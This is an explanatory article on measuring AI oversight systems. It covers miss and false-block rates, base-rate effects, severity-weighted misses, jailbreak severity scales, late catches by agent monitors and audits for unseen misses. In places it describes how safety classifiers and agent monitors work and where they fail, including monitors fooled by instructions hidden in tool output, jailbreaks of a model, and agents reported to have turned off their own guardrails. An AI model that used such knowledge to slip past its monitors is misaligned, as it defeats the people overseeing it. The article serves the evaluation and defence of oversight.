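# Measuring AI oversight: harmful misses, false blocks, near misses and downstream impact

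## What does an oversight system decide, and why is accuracy a poor summary?

An AI oversight system is the set of classifiers, monitors, rules and people that decide whether to allow, block, reroute or escalate a user's request, the text a model writes, or an agent's next step. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by running commands and calling other software. Developers run oversight systems because a model that helps a biologist or a security engineer can also help someone do damage, and because agents make damaging mistakes of their own. Measuring oversight means finding out how often these decisions are wrong, in which direction, and with what consequences.

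A harmful miss is a harmful request, output or action that the oversight system let through or stopped too late. A false block is a legitimate request or action that the system wrongly judged harmful and therefore refused, degraded, rerouted or delayed. In a near miss, one or more safeguards failed but the harm did not occur. Downstream impact is the change in outcomes for people and institutions that the system causes, compared with what would have happened without it.

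### What the system receives and what it can do

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier replaces the person who would otherwise approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the system handles each action. It allows file reads and text searches automatically because they are on a fixed list of safe tools. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web fetches and most other actions go to the classifier. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons through whatever the first stage flagged.

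The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent's arguments cannot influence the classifier's decision. The drawback is that if an agent cancels a job by number, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

Other systems examine more material. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Opus 5 check every request and everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system that starts with probes that use little compute to detect patterns in a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer that examines reasoning and tool use, and then an investigating agent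 that reconstructs what happened.

Allowing and blocking are only two of the possible actions. A system can fall back by sending the request to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8 and notified the user. A system can also escalate to a person. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes Anthropic's monitoring service for businesses, which sends flagged transcripts to the customer's own security team. Finally, a system can let something pass but log it for later review. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable tier of models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that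 clears its first layer for a second check.

The middle options make errors harder to count. A programmer whose harmless question is sent to a weaker model gets an answer, but this still counts as a false block. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts these fallbacks at under 5% of sessions on average. An error rate can't be derived from this trigger rate because it combines correct catches, mistakes and blocks intended by policy. Anthropic had chosen, for the time being, to reroute most biology and chemistry requests.

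### The four outcomes

If any intervention counts as a flag, every decision has one of four possible outcomes. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is then 0.01%. Monitor A flags 90% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 caught (true positives) | about 5,000 false blocks (false positives) |
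| Let through | 10 harmful misses (false negatives) | about 994,900 rightly allowed (true negatives) |

The usual rates are ratios of these counts, and they differ mainly in what goes underneath the line.

- Catch rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the system flags: 90 / 100 = 90%. The miss rate is the remainder, 10%.
- False-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags: 5,000 / 999,900, or about 0.5%.
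- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 90 / 5,090, or about 1.8%.
- Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right: (90 + 994,900) / 1,000,000, or about 99.5%.

A reviewer working through Monitor A's flags would open about 57 of them for each harmful request found. The monitor flags only 0.5% of harmless requests, but these outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to one, so more than 98% of its flags are errors. This surprises people who read "0.5% false positives" as the share of flags that are wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

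A system that allows every request catches nothing harmful, but its accuracy is 99.99% because it is right about all 999,900 harmless requests. That is higher than Monitor A's accuracy. Adding a monitor raises accuracy only if it flags more harmful requests than harmless ones, which means its precision must exceed 50%. Few monitors will manage that for a rare harm. To be more accurate than the system that allows everything, while still catching 90% of harmful requests, Monitor A would have to cut its false blocks from about 5,000 to fewer than 90.

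A working monitor and a broken one can also have the same accuracy. A monitor that caught none of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flagged 4,910 harmless ones would match Monitor A's score. Accuracy counts a miss and a false block equally, but hardly anyone running an oversight system considers them equally bad. Choosing a threshold based on the harm from each kind of error requires stating how many false blocks are as bad as one miss.

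Reporting the two error rates separately avoids this, and Anthropic does so for auto mode. The full pipeline had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% and missed 6.6%, so adding the second stage cut false blocks about twentyfold but more than doubled the misses. Precision, the share of blocks that are correct, can't be calculated from these figures because the two samples are separate and neither gives the base rate. If one tool call in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of the blocks would be correct, and if one in 10,000 were, about 2% would be.

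All of this assumes that someone knows which items are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open safety classifier, attributes 77% of the classifier's apparent misses on public benchmarks to wrong labels, where annotators had marked harmless jokes and paraphrasing exercises as harmful. It attributes only 3% of the apparent false blocks to wrong labels. A developer has an interest in blaming the labels for its classifier's misses, so the 77% figure needs an independent check. But if it is even roughly right, wrong labels alone can make a published miss rate several times too high.

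### Why test scores do not carry over to live traffic

Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The monitor's behaviour determines *c* and *f*, but the base rate depends on the traffic or, for a test set, on whoever put it together. F1, a popular single score, also depends on the base rate because it is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate: 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate).

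Test sets tend to contain a much higher share of harmful cases than live traffic does. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) evaluates guardrail classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), a study of classifiers that must work on unfinished responses, 3.7% of the data are harmful, a low share for this field. The next table shows results for Monitor A, unchanged, on both mixes and on the live traffic from the example.

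| Share harmful | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of allowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 50% |
| 3.7% | 87.4% | 88.7% | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 99.5% | 99.99% |

The monitor is the same in every row. If a team staffed its review desk based on the 99.4% precision from the balanced test, it would find that almost every item in its queue was harmless. Accuracy rises as the monitor's flags become less useful.

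F1 is still a better guide than accuracy within one fixed test set, which is why the partial-generation study prefers it. It is unreliable for comparing scores across test sets with different proportions of harmful examples, or for predicting performance in deployment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) drops F1 because it changes with prevalence, and instead reports the catch rate at a capped false-positive rate.

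In the extreme case, a test set contains no harmless items, so every flag is correct and a classifier that flags everything gets a perfect score. *Baszta* (2026), a report on a Polish-language safety classifier, describes how tuning thresholds on such a benchmark inflated the headline score and left false positives undetected. Retuned on a mix that included safe text, the classifier had an F1 of 0.952, averaged over its harm categories, but it wrongly flagged 5.5% of safe text. At that rate, a million harmless messages would produce 55,000 false blocks.

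Unlike precision, catch rate and false-positive rate do not depend on the base rate, so they are easier to compare across settings. They still depend on what kinds of harmful and harmless items the test contains. A classifier built to recognise harmful content, for example, covers only part of what an agent can do wrong. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier, on two sets. It caught 85% of curated violations, with 9% false blocks, and 54% of instructions planted in an agent's tools to hijack it, with 10% false blocks.

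This problem is common. In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how often each kind of request occurs in real use, systems with similar benchmark scores differed by a factor of ten in estimated risk. The frequency estimates are uncertain, which is a reason to show the result under several base rates.

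### What to count

An oversight system's rates depend on the unit counted, which can be a message, a session, a user or a whole agent run. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The per-user rate is about seven times the per-message rate, though both describe the same phenomenon.

Error rates also change when they are counted per session instead of per request, and not all in one direction. Suppose that Monitor A's million requests arrive in 50,000 sessions of 20, and that the 100 harmful requests are in ten of those sessions, ten in each. If errors are independent, the false-positive rate rises from 0.5% per request to 9.5% per session, because a harmless session has 20 chances to be flagged. The monitor will almost certainly flag something in each harmful session, so the catch rate rises from 90% to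 nearly 100%, but precision drops to about 0.2%. If the ten misses all fall in one session, however, the catch rate per session is 90% again, and an entire harmful conversation goes unflagged. Real errors do tend to cluster, since whatever caused the classifier's first error is usually still there in the next message.

False blocks add up more for agents because their runs are long. At a false block rate of 0.4% per tool call, a run with 100 checked calls has about a one in three chance of at least one false block, again if errors are independent. Anthropic limits the disruption by returning each denial to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another route. Ending the session instead would have made long tasks impractical. At Gusto, a payroll company whose engineers use auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default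 in Claude Code* (2026). That figure includes both correct and mistaken denials.

Some harms appear only across a whole conversation. Writing about context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. If no single message is harmful, a message-by-message count includes no miss, even if the conversation ends in harm.

The unit used for counting can also make a system appear to have few problems. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, with about 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest severity. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, but it does not give the base rate of misbehaviour, because misbehaviour that the monitor misses raises no alert.

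The unit of measurement should depend on the decision at stake. Reviewers' workload depends on the number of flags, and a user's patience depends on the number of interruptions per session. The harm done often depends on whether a whole run reached its goal.

### From measurement to assurance

Monitor A's 90% is a measurement. It becomes part of an assurance programme when someone has said in advance what the figure has to show and what will happen if it does not. Safety engineers write this down as a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. (Anthropic's business monitoring service uses "Safety Case" for something else, the file it opens when it flags a risk.)

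An evaluation needs to start with a claim specific enough to be proven false, such as "In live traffic, the monitor catches at least 85% of requests in this category, and interrupts fewer than 2% of legitimate sessions." Knowing only that "the monitor is 99.5% accurate" isn't enough to make a decision. The claim also needs a comparison. Anthropic describes auto mode's 17% miss rate as a substantial improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully approve each action by hand.

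A single percentage can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Fraunhofer IKS's *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety* gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that recognised 470 construction signs and missed 10, a catch rate of 98%. Fraunhofer's cautious estimate is 96% after allowing for the small sample, and 95% after also allowing for doubt about how well the model's confidence scores match reality. The measured rate would support a claim of "at least 97%", but neither cautious estimate would. Even a sound figure covers only one component. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good benchmark results are necessary but do not establish safety, since accidents can happen when every part works to specification.

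Finally, the operator has to decide what it will do if the evidence falls short. It may lower the threshold, withdraw a feature or return decisions to people, but the choice has to be binding before a bad figure arrives, while nobody has a reason to argue with it. OpenAI has adopted a strict version of this for its own agents. It will automatically terminate any agent workload that lacks a valid safety case, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*.

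## Which misses matter most?

Suppose Monitor B screens the same 100 harmful requests as Monitor A and also misses 10, so both have a miss rate of 10%. Of the 100 requests, 99 would cause minor damage and one would help someone shut down a hospital's network. Monitor A's 10 misses are all minor, while Monitor B misses nine minor requests and the hospital request. If each minor request has a weight of 1 and the hospital request has a weight of 1,000, Monitor A's misses add up to 10 and Monitor B's to 1,009.

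### Weights and bands

To do this for a real service, an operator sorts harmful events into severity bands, which group events by how much harm they could do, and gives each band a weight. Write *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on for the number of misses in each band, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the weights. The severity-weighted miss total is then

total = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …

The weighted miss rate is the total weight of the missed events divided by the combined weight of all harmful events, caught or missed. The 100 requests have a combined weight of 1,099, so Monitor A let through 0.9% of the weighted harm and Monitor B let through 92%.

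The weights reflect a judgement about how many minor harms are as bad as one serious harm, and the ranking of two monitors can depend on it. On a larger test set, Monitor B might again miss nine minor requests and one serious one, while Monitor C misses 500 minor requests and no serious ones. With a weight of 1,000 for the serious request, Monitor B is worse, by 1,009 to 500. With a weight of 100, Monitor C is worse, by 500 to 109. The two monitors tie at a weight of 491, and few operators could explain why their own weight should be above or below that.

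Reporting each band separately avoids the problem and lets readers apply their own weights. In the opening example, Monitor A missed 10 of the 99 minor requests and caught the only serious one, while Monitor B missed 9 minor requests and the serious one. However, the top band usually contains very few events. If there is only one serious request to catch, a monitor that catches just half of all serious requests still has an even chance of a clean record. The weighted total has the same weakness, since a single serious miss changes it by 1,000, but it doesn't show how few serious requests there were. It makes sense to publish the counts for each band first, and then the total under two or three sets of weights.

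Bands also show changes that a plain count does not. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analysed 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the team's scoring system rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. The sample covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could assess in detail, so undetected misuse may look different.

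In the same analysis, the stage at which attackers used AI was a better guide to assigning a band than the number of techniques they used. Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by that number, but the least skilled people in this sample used about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. About 67% used AI to help with preparation, such as writing malware, and only 6.5% used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered.

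### Grading jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. In 2026, after Amazon found one for Fable 5, the US government restricted exports of the model, which was then unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because less capable models could find the same security holes. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees, but acknowledges very limited knowledge of the specifics. The two sides had no common scale for judging how serious the jailbreak was.

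When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that CJS is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners helping to draft it. CJS grades a technique, and one technique can cause thousands of misses or none, so a CJS level is closer to a forecast of damage than to a weight for a miss that has already happened.

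The scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 means expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score drops if the attacker needs expertise to tell which outputs work.
- Breadth is the number of distinct offensive tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
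- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The sum of the four scores determines a level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, illustrates CJS-4 with a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 with an attack example of the kind found in common tutorials.

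If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or public it is. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough on its own (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other open findings.

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a software flaw that let attackers run their own code on a target. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, when every scanner detects it, the capability gain is zero and the level is CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same. By contrast, the base part of a CVSS score stays constant over time, as CloudSEK's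 *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* explains. *Log4shell*, a paper on the flaw's effect on web security, notes that the flaw received the maximum CVSS rating of 10.

A moving baseline suits Anthropic's question, which is how much danger the AI adds, but it is less suited to tracking an oversight system over time. If a developer regrades last year's jailbreaks against this year's tools, some will drop a level or more even though its monitor has not improved. Any CJS level therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the scorer used for comparison. The baseline also depends on competitors. Once several companies have released models that can do something dangerous, each can cite the others' models and score its own jailbreak at zero.

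Adding up the axis scores is a more basic problem. The scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank cases without measuring how far apart they are. One jailbreak might score 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other axes, and another might score 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. Both total 7, but a narrow, obscure technique that gives expert-level help is unlikely to be exactly as serious as a somewhat broader, better-known one that gives hardly any help.

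Adding the scores is reasonable in principle because expected harm is roughly the product of the damage each use can do, the number of uses and the chance that someone tries. Adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, so if every step on every axis multiplied harm by the same factor, the sum would rank jailbreaks correctly. Anthropic does call the scale "logarithmic in spirit". But the sum is still a convention for sorting cases rather than a measurement, because nobody has shown so far that a step in discoverability multiplies harm by as much as a step in capability gain.

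For the same reason, CJS levels can't serve as weights in a severity-weighted total. If each level is three times as serious as the one below, one CJS-4 jailbreak equals 27 at CJS-1. With a factor of five it equals 125, and with a factor of ten, 1,000. "Several times" could mean a factor of three or five, so the total could change several-fold without any change in the evidence. Averaging the levels is worse, because it treats a CJS-4 and a CJS-0 as equivalent to two CJS-2s.

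The capability gain score matters most, because a zero there overrides everything else and the person who sets it often has an interest in the result. For example, researchers who find a jailbreak in Fable 5 submit it to Anthropic for review. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave writes that developers listen to outside testers but contest severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave has a stake too, because he leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. The raise-only rule prevents a developer from lowering a finding's severity once the scores are in, but it doesn't require anyone to correct a capability gain score that was too low from the start.

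A scorer could test part of this judgement by giving the same tasks to other available models and tools, recording how often they succeed, and publishing the results. The strongest evidence for Anthropic's view in the Fable 5 dispute came from this kind of test, although Techzine notes that the company tried only a handful of models. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, because the jailbreak will appear to add nothing if the scorer tests only flaws that every model can find.

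The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding companies are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since proposed a similar framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scorer rates each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures. Capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Separating the two is an improvement, because a severe jailbreak that almost nobody can find calls for a different response from a mild one that everybody knows. But the framework still adds them into a final rating, and its baseline also moves. It also makes it harder to settle who should judge, because a capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards, which outsiders can rarely test. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December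 and advises against relying on version 1.0 before then.

### Harms without an attacker

CJS covers cybersecurity, and its main axis assumes an attacker who already has other tools. The same idea would apply to biological weapons, where those other tools are textbooks and laboratories. It does not fit an agent that mistakenly deletes its user's database. No attacker gains any capability, so the event would score zero however much the user lost.

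General scales start from the harm itself. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested one on ten real and structured incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The scale has five levels and is applied separately to each category of harm. Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic) can trigger international escalation. The scale is part of a longer procedure that also includes checking, for example, whether AI was a cause and whether the harm crosses borders. Five incidents ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in no action.

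The procedure worked well for sudden, individually severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign. It worked less well for non-consensual deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users. Neither reached Level 4 in any category, although regulators had treated both as severe. Each scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale does not combine scores across categories. The procedure escalated them only because another step groups related incidents and assesses them together.

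Here the weighted total has an advantage over separate bands, because it shows harm that builds up across many less severe events. At its peak, the deepfake incident produced about 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues judge that a single image might score 2 or 3 and the whole pattern 4 or 5. An operator who looked only for events in the top band would find none. If each image had a weight of 1, the total would pass 1,000, the weight of the hospital request, in about nine minutes. Whether a thousand such images equal one hospital shutdown is a moral judgement.

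Legal thresholds can also miss accumulated or moderate harm. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets one of its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach affecting 10,000 users and causing documented psychological harm would fall below both limits. For ongoing harms, they suggest following the example of banks, which track fraud losses against a baseline and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. An operator would respond when the rate or severity of harm rises abnormally, because an alarm triggered by any harm would go off every day.

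Regulators and researchers have not agreed on bands either. The EU AI Act ties its reporting deadlines to the type of harm, with two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard classification of AI incidents and notes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. An operator can measure this disagreement by having two reviewers independently band the same sample of misses. If they often differ by a band, a small change in the weighted total means little.

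### Catches that come too late

A monitor that flags an agent after the agent has sent out stolen passwords has detected the harm without preventing it. That is a harmful miss, but most benchmarks count it as a catch because they measure only whether the monitor flagged the transcript at some point.

Pramod and colleagues built their October 2026 benchmark to measure the difference. It contains about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some, a user pursues a harmful goal through requests that each look harmless. In others, an instruction hidden in a tool's output redirects the agent. The rest are controls, including transcripts in which the agent refuses. The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, which differ in how much of the transcript they read and what they judge.

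For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window. It opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes with the action that accomplishes the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a password-stealing email at message 25 and passes the stolen data on at message 68. A first flag at message 1 is early, one at message 30 is timely, and one at message 71 is late. The catch rate is then a sum of three shares:

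catch rate = early + timely + late.

The benchmark's "interval credit" is the timely share alone.

The researchers also report AUC, the area under the curve that plots catch rate against false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. AUC is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0.5 for random guessing. It does not reflect when the score rose.

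The table shows how four monitors performed on the harmful goals spread over many requests. All four run on Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. In the last two columns, each monitor may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Catch rate | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Whole conversation; the intent behind the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
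| Whole conversation; the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations extracted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUC and catch rate has the lowest timely share. Even the best configuration put its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts. These timely shares are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best threshold for each monitor on the same data they used for scoring. When they fixed the thresholds in advance on other transcripts, the timely share on Gemma fell by a further 12 percentage points on average.

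Almost all of the drop for the monitor in the second row comes from flags that were too early. An early flag that stops the agent does prevent the harm, so the drop doesn't mean that this monitor misses 83% of harm. Many of its flags fell on the user's message immediately before the agent committed itself, and these should hardly count as failures. When the researchers also counted flags up to four messages before the window as timely, the timely share rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they checked, and the ranking stayed the same.

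Early flags are still suspect, because a monitor may be reacting to how a conversation sounds rather than to what the agent does. In a sample of 21 early flags, many were on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm, and one came before anything harmful had appeared. On most models, monitors designed to judge the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent refused the harmful request at the point where it would otherwise have committed to it.

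What the monitor judges matters more when instructions are hidden in tool output. The monitor that reads the whole conversation for the intent behind the tasks has an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, and it flags at least 63% of harmless transcripts at every threshold. When the monitor judges the agent's current action instead, the AUC is 0.99 and 95% of first flags are timely. The median window in these transcripts is two messages, compared with ten for goals spread over many requests. A person who reads the alert an hour later will usually be too late, so a timely flag prevents harm only if the system blocks or pauses the agent automatically.

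The benchmark has weaknesses, especially in its timing scores. One AI model wrote all the agent's messages and simulated the tools, and AI raters decided where the window opens in the transcripts with spread-out goals. When a different model relabelled 40 of these transcripts, its choice matched the original message in 67.5% of cases, and moving the window's opening by one message can turn a timely flag into an early one. The 10% limit on false positives is also generous, at 20 times Monitor A's rate.

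An operator can still use the three-way split on its own traffic. Suppose a monitor flags 20 of 100 harmful agent runs early, 62 in time and 8 late, and never flags the other 10. Its catch rate is 90%, but there are at least 18 harmful misses, because the 8 late catches count as misses too. If early flags only alert a reviewer, who sees nothing wrong yet and lets the agent continue, the 20 early catches could also be misses, for a total of up to 38.

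Late catches also need a severity band, based on the irreversible harm the agent had already done. If a monitor stops an agent after it has deleted files that have a backup, the miss may belong in a low band. Nobody can undo the theft of data, so a flag one message after the transfer should get the same weight as no flag.

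## How can anyone count misses that went unnoticed?

A harmful miss raises no alert, so an operator can't count its misses by reading the alert log. In the example of a million requests, Monitor A let through about 995,000, and nothing distinguishes the 10 harmful ones from the rest. The operator has to estimate their number by reading a sample of what it allowed, planting known harmful requests, comparing what two separate channels found, or searching old logs once it knows what to look for. Each method can give a badly wrong figure, mostly because the misses that are hardest to catch are also the hardest to count.

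### Random audits

The simplest method is to draw allowed requests at random and have people read them. If they find *m* misses in *n* requests, and the system allowed *N* requests in total, the estimated total number of misses is *N* × *m*/*n*. For a rare harm, reviewers will usually find no misses, and the resulting estimate of zero is unreliable.

An audit that finds no misses can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If a share *q* of the allowed requests are misses, the chance of finding none in *n* random requests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so after a clean audit of *n* requests, the upper limit on the share is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than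 30 and advises asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects.

Suppose Monitor A's operator audits 10,000 allowed requests and finds no misses. The upper limit on the miss rate is 0.03%, or about 300 misses among the 995,000 allowed requests. Since the monitor caught 90 harmful requests, its catch rate could be as low as 90/390, or 23%. To rule out more than 20 misses, the operator would need to audit about 149,000 requests (3 × 995,000 / 20) and find no misses. An exact calculation gives somewhat fewer, because the audit would then cover 15% of the traffic. At two minutes per request, 149,000 audits would take almost 5,000 hours.

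An audit that large would probably find at least one miss. The chance is 80% if the traffic contains 10. Finding just one would raise the upper limit from 20 misses to about 32, so the operator would fail to prove its claim even though the claim is true.

The rule gives a ceiling, which people sometimes mistake for an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this problem in drug safety, where the rule can make a side effect that nobody saw in trials seem more common than it is. For Monitor A, the ceiling of 300 is thirty times the true number.

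The rule also assumes that the operator chose the audit's size in advance. A team that restarts its count after every find, and stops at the first clean run of 10,000, will eventually get a clean run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a bound that holds however often the tester looks at the results and whenever they stop.

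Their bound applies to a related quantity, the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If an audit of 10,000 agent sessions finds 12 kinds of miss, five of them only once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 5 in 10,000. This helps a developer who fixes each kind of failure as it appears decide when to stop looking. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tested an estimate of this type on simulated software bugs and found that it was slightly too high on average, which is safer than too low. After 25 simulated user encounters, the estimated share of encounters involving undiscovered bugs was 29.3%, and the true share was 27.7%.

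### Auditing by suspicion score

Reviewers will find more misses if they look where misses are likely. A request that scored just below the monitor's threshold is more likely to be harmful than one that scored near zero. The operator can therefore audit high-scoring requests more heavily, and then weight each miss by the number of requests it stands for:

estimated misses = the sum, over all misses found, of 1 / (the chance that the audit would pick that request).

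The next table divides Monitor A's allowed traffic into two score bands and splits the same 10,000 audits equally between them.

| Score band | Allowed | Audited | Misses found | Estimated misses | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 25,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 10 | about 31 |
| All lower scores | 970,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | about 580 |

Each request in the top band had a one in five chance of being audited, so each miss found there counts as five. The total estimate of 10 happens to be exactly right, whereas a random audit of the same size would probably have found nothing. But the upper limit is worse, at about 580 for the lower band alone compared with 300 for the random audit, because only half the reviews went to the band that holds 97% of the traffic. A single miss found in that band would count as 194 and raise the total estimate from 10 to 204.

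*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) gives the general formula for the variance of the overall estimate, which is the sum of the bands' variances, each multiplied by the square of that band's share of the traffic. The lower band has 39 times as much traffic as the top one, so its variance counts about 1,500 times as much. An audit sample without misses hides this because it gives an estimated variance of zero. An operator should therefore publish the upper limit for the lower band next to the overall estimate.

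This method saves work when errors are fairly common. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which about 100,000 were toxic. A simple keyword filter caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The researchers scored the remaining comments with a separate classifier, divided them into bins of equal size, and labelled a small pilot sample in each bin to see where more labels would help most. The best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate, to within 20%, the share of toxic comments that remained. Because people make the final decision on each sampled comment, a poor classifier wastes labels but does not bias the estimate.

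*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines bands with score-based sampling inside each band, and the gains vary by dataset. On handwritten digits with a 1% error rate, the estimate from 100 labels had about one-ninth of the squared error of an estimate from a random sample. On two other datasets, dividing the data into bands gave slightly or clearly worse results than score-based sampling alone. The lowest error rate tested was 0.44%, over 400 times the share of misses in Monitor A's allowed traffic.

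The monitor's own score is not much help in finding its most confident mistakes. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) points out that neural networks' scores often don't match real probabilities, especially for rare categories. If Monitor A gives a new type of attack a score near zero, the attack falls in the score range that auditors check least. Choosing the audit sample with a second classifier trained on different data reduces this risk.

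### Seeded tests

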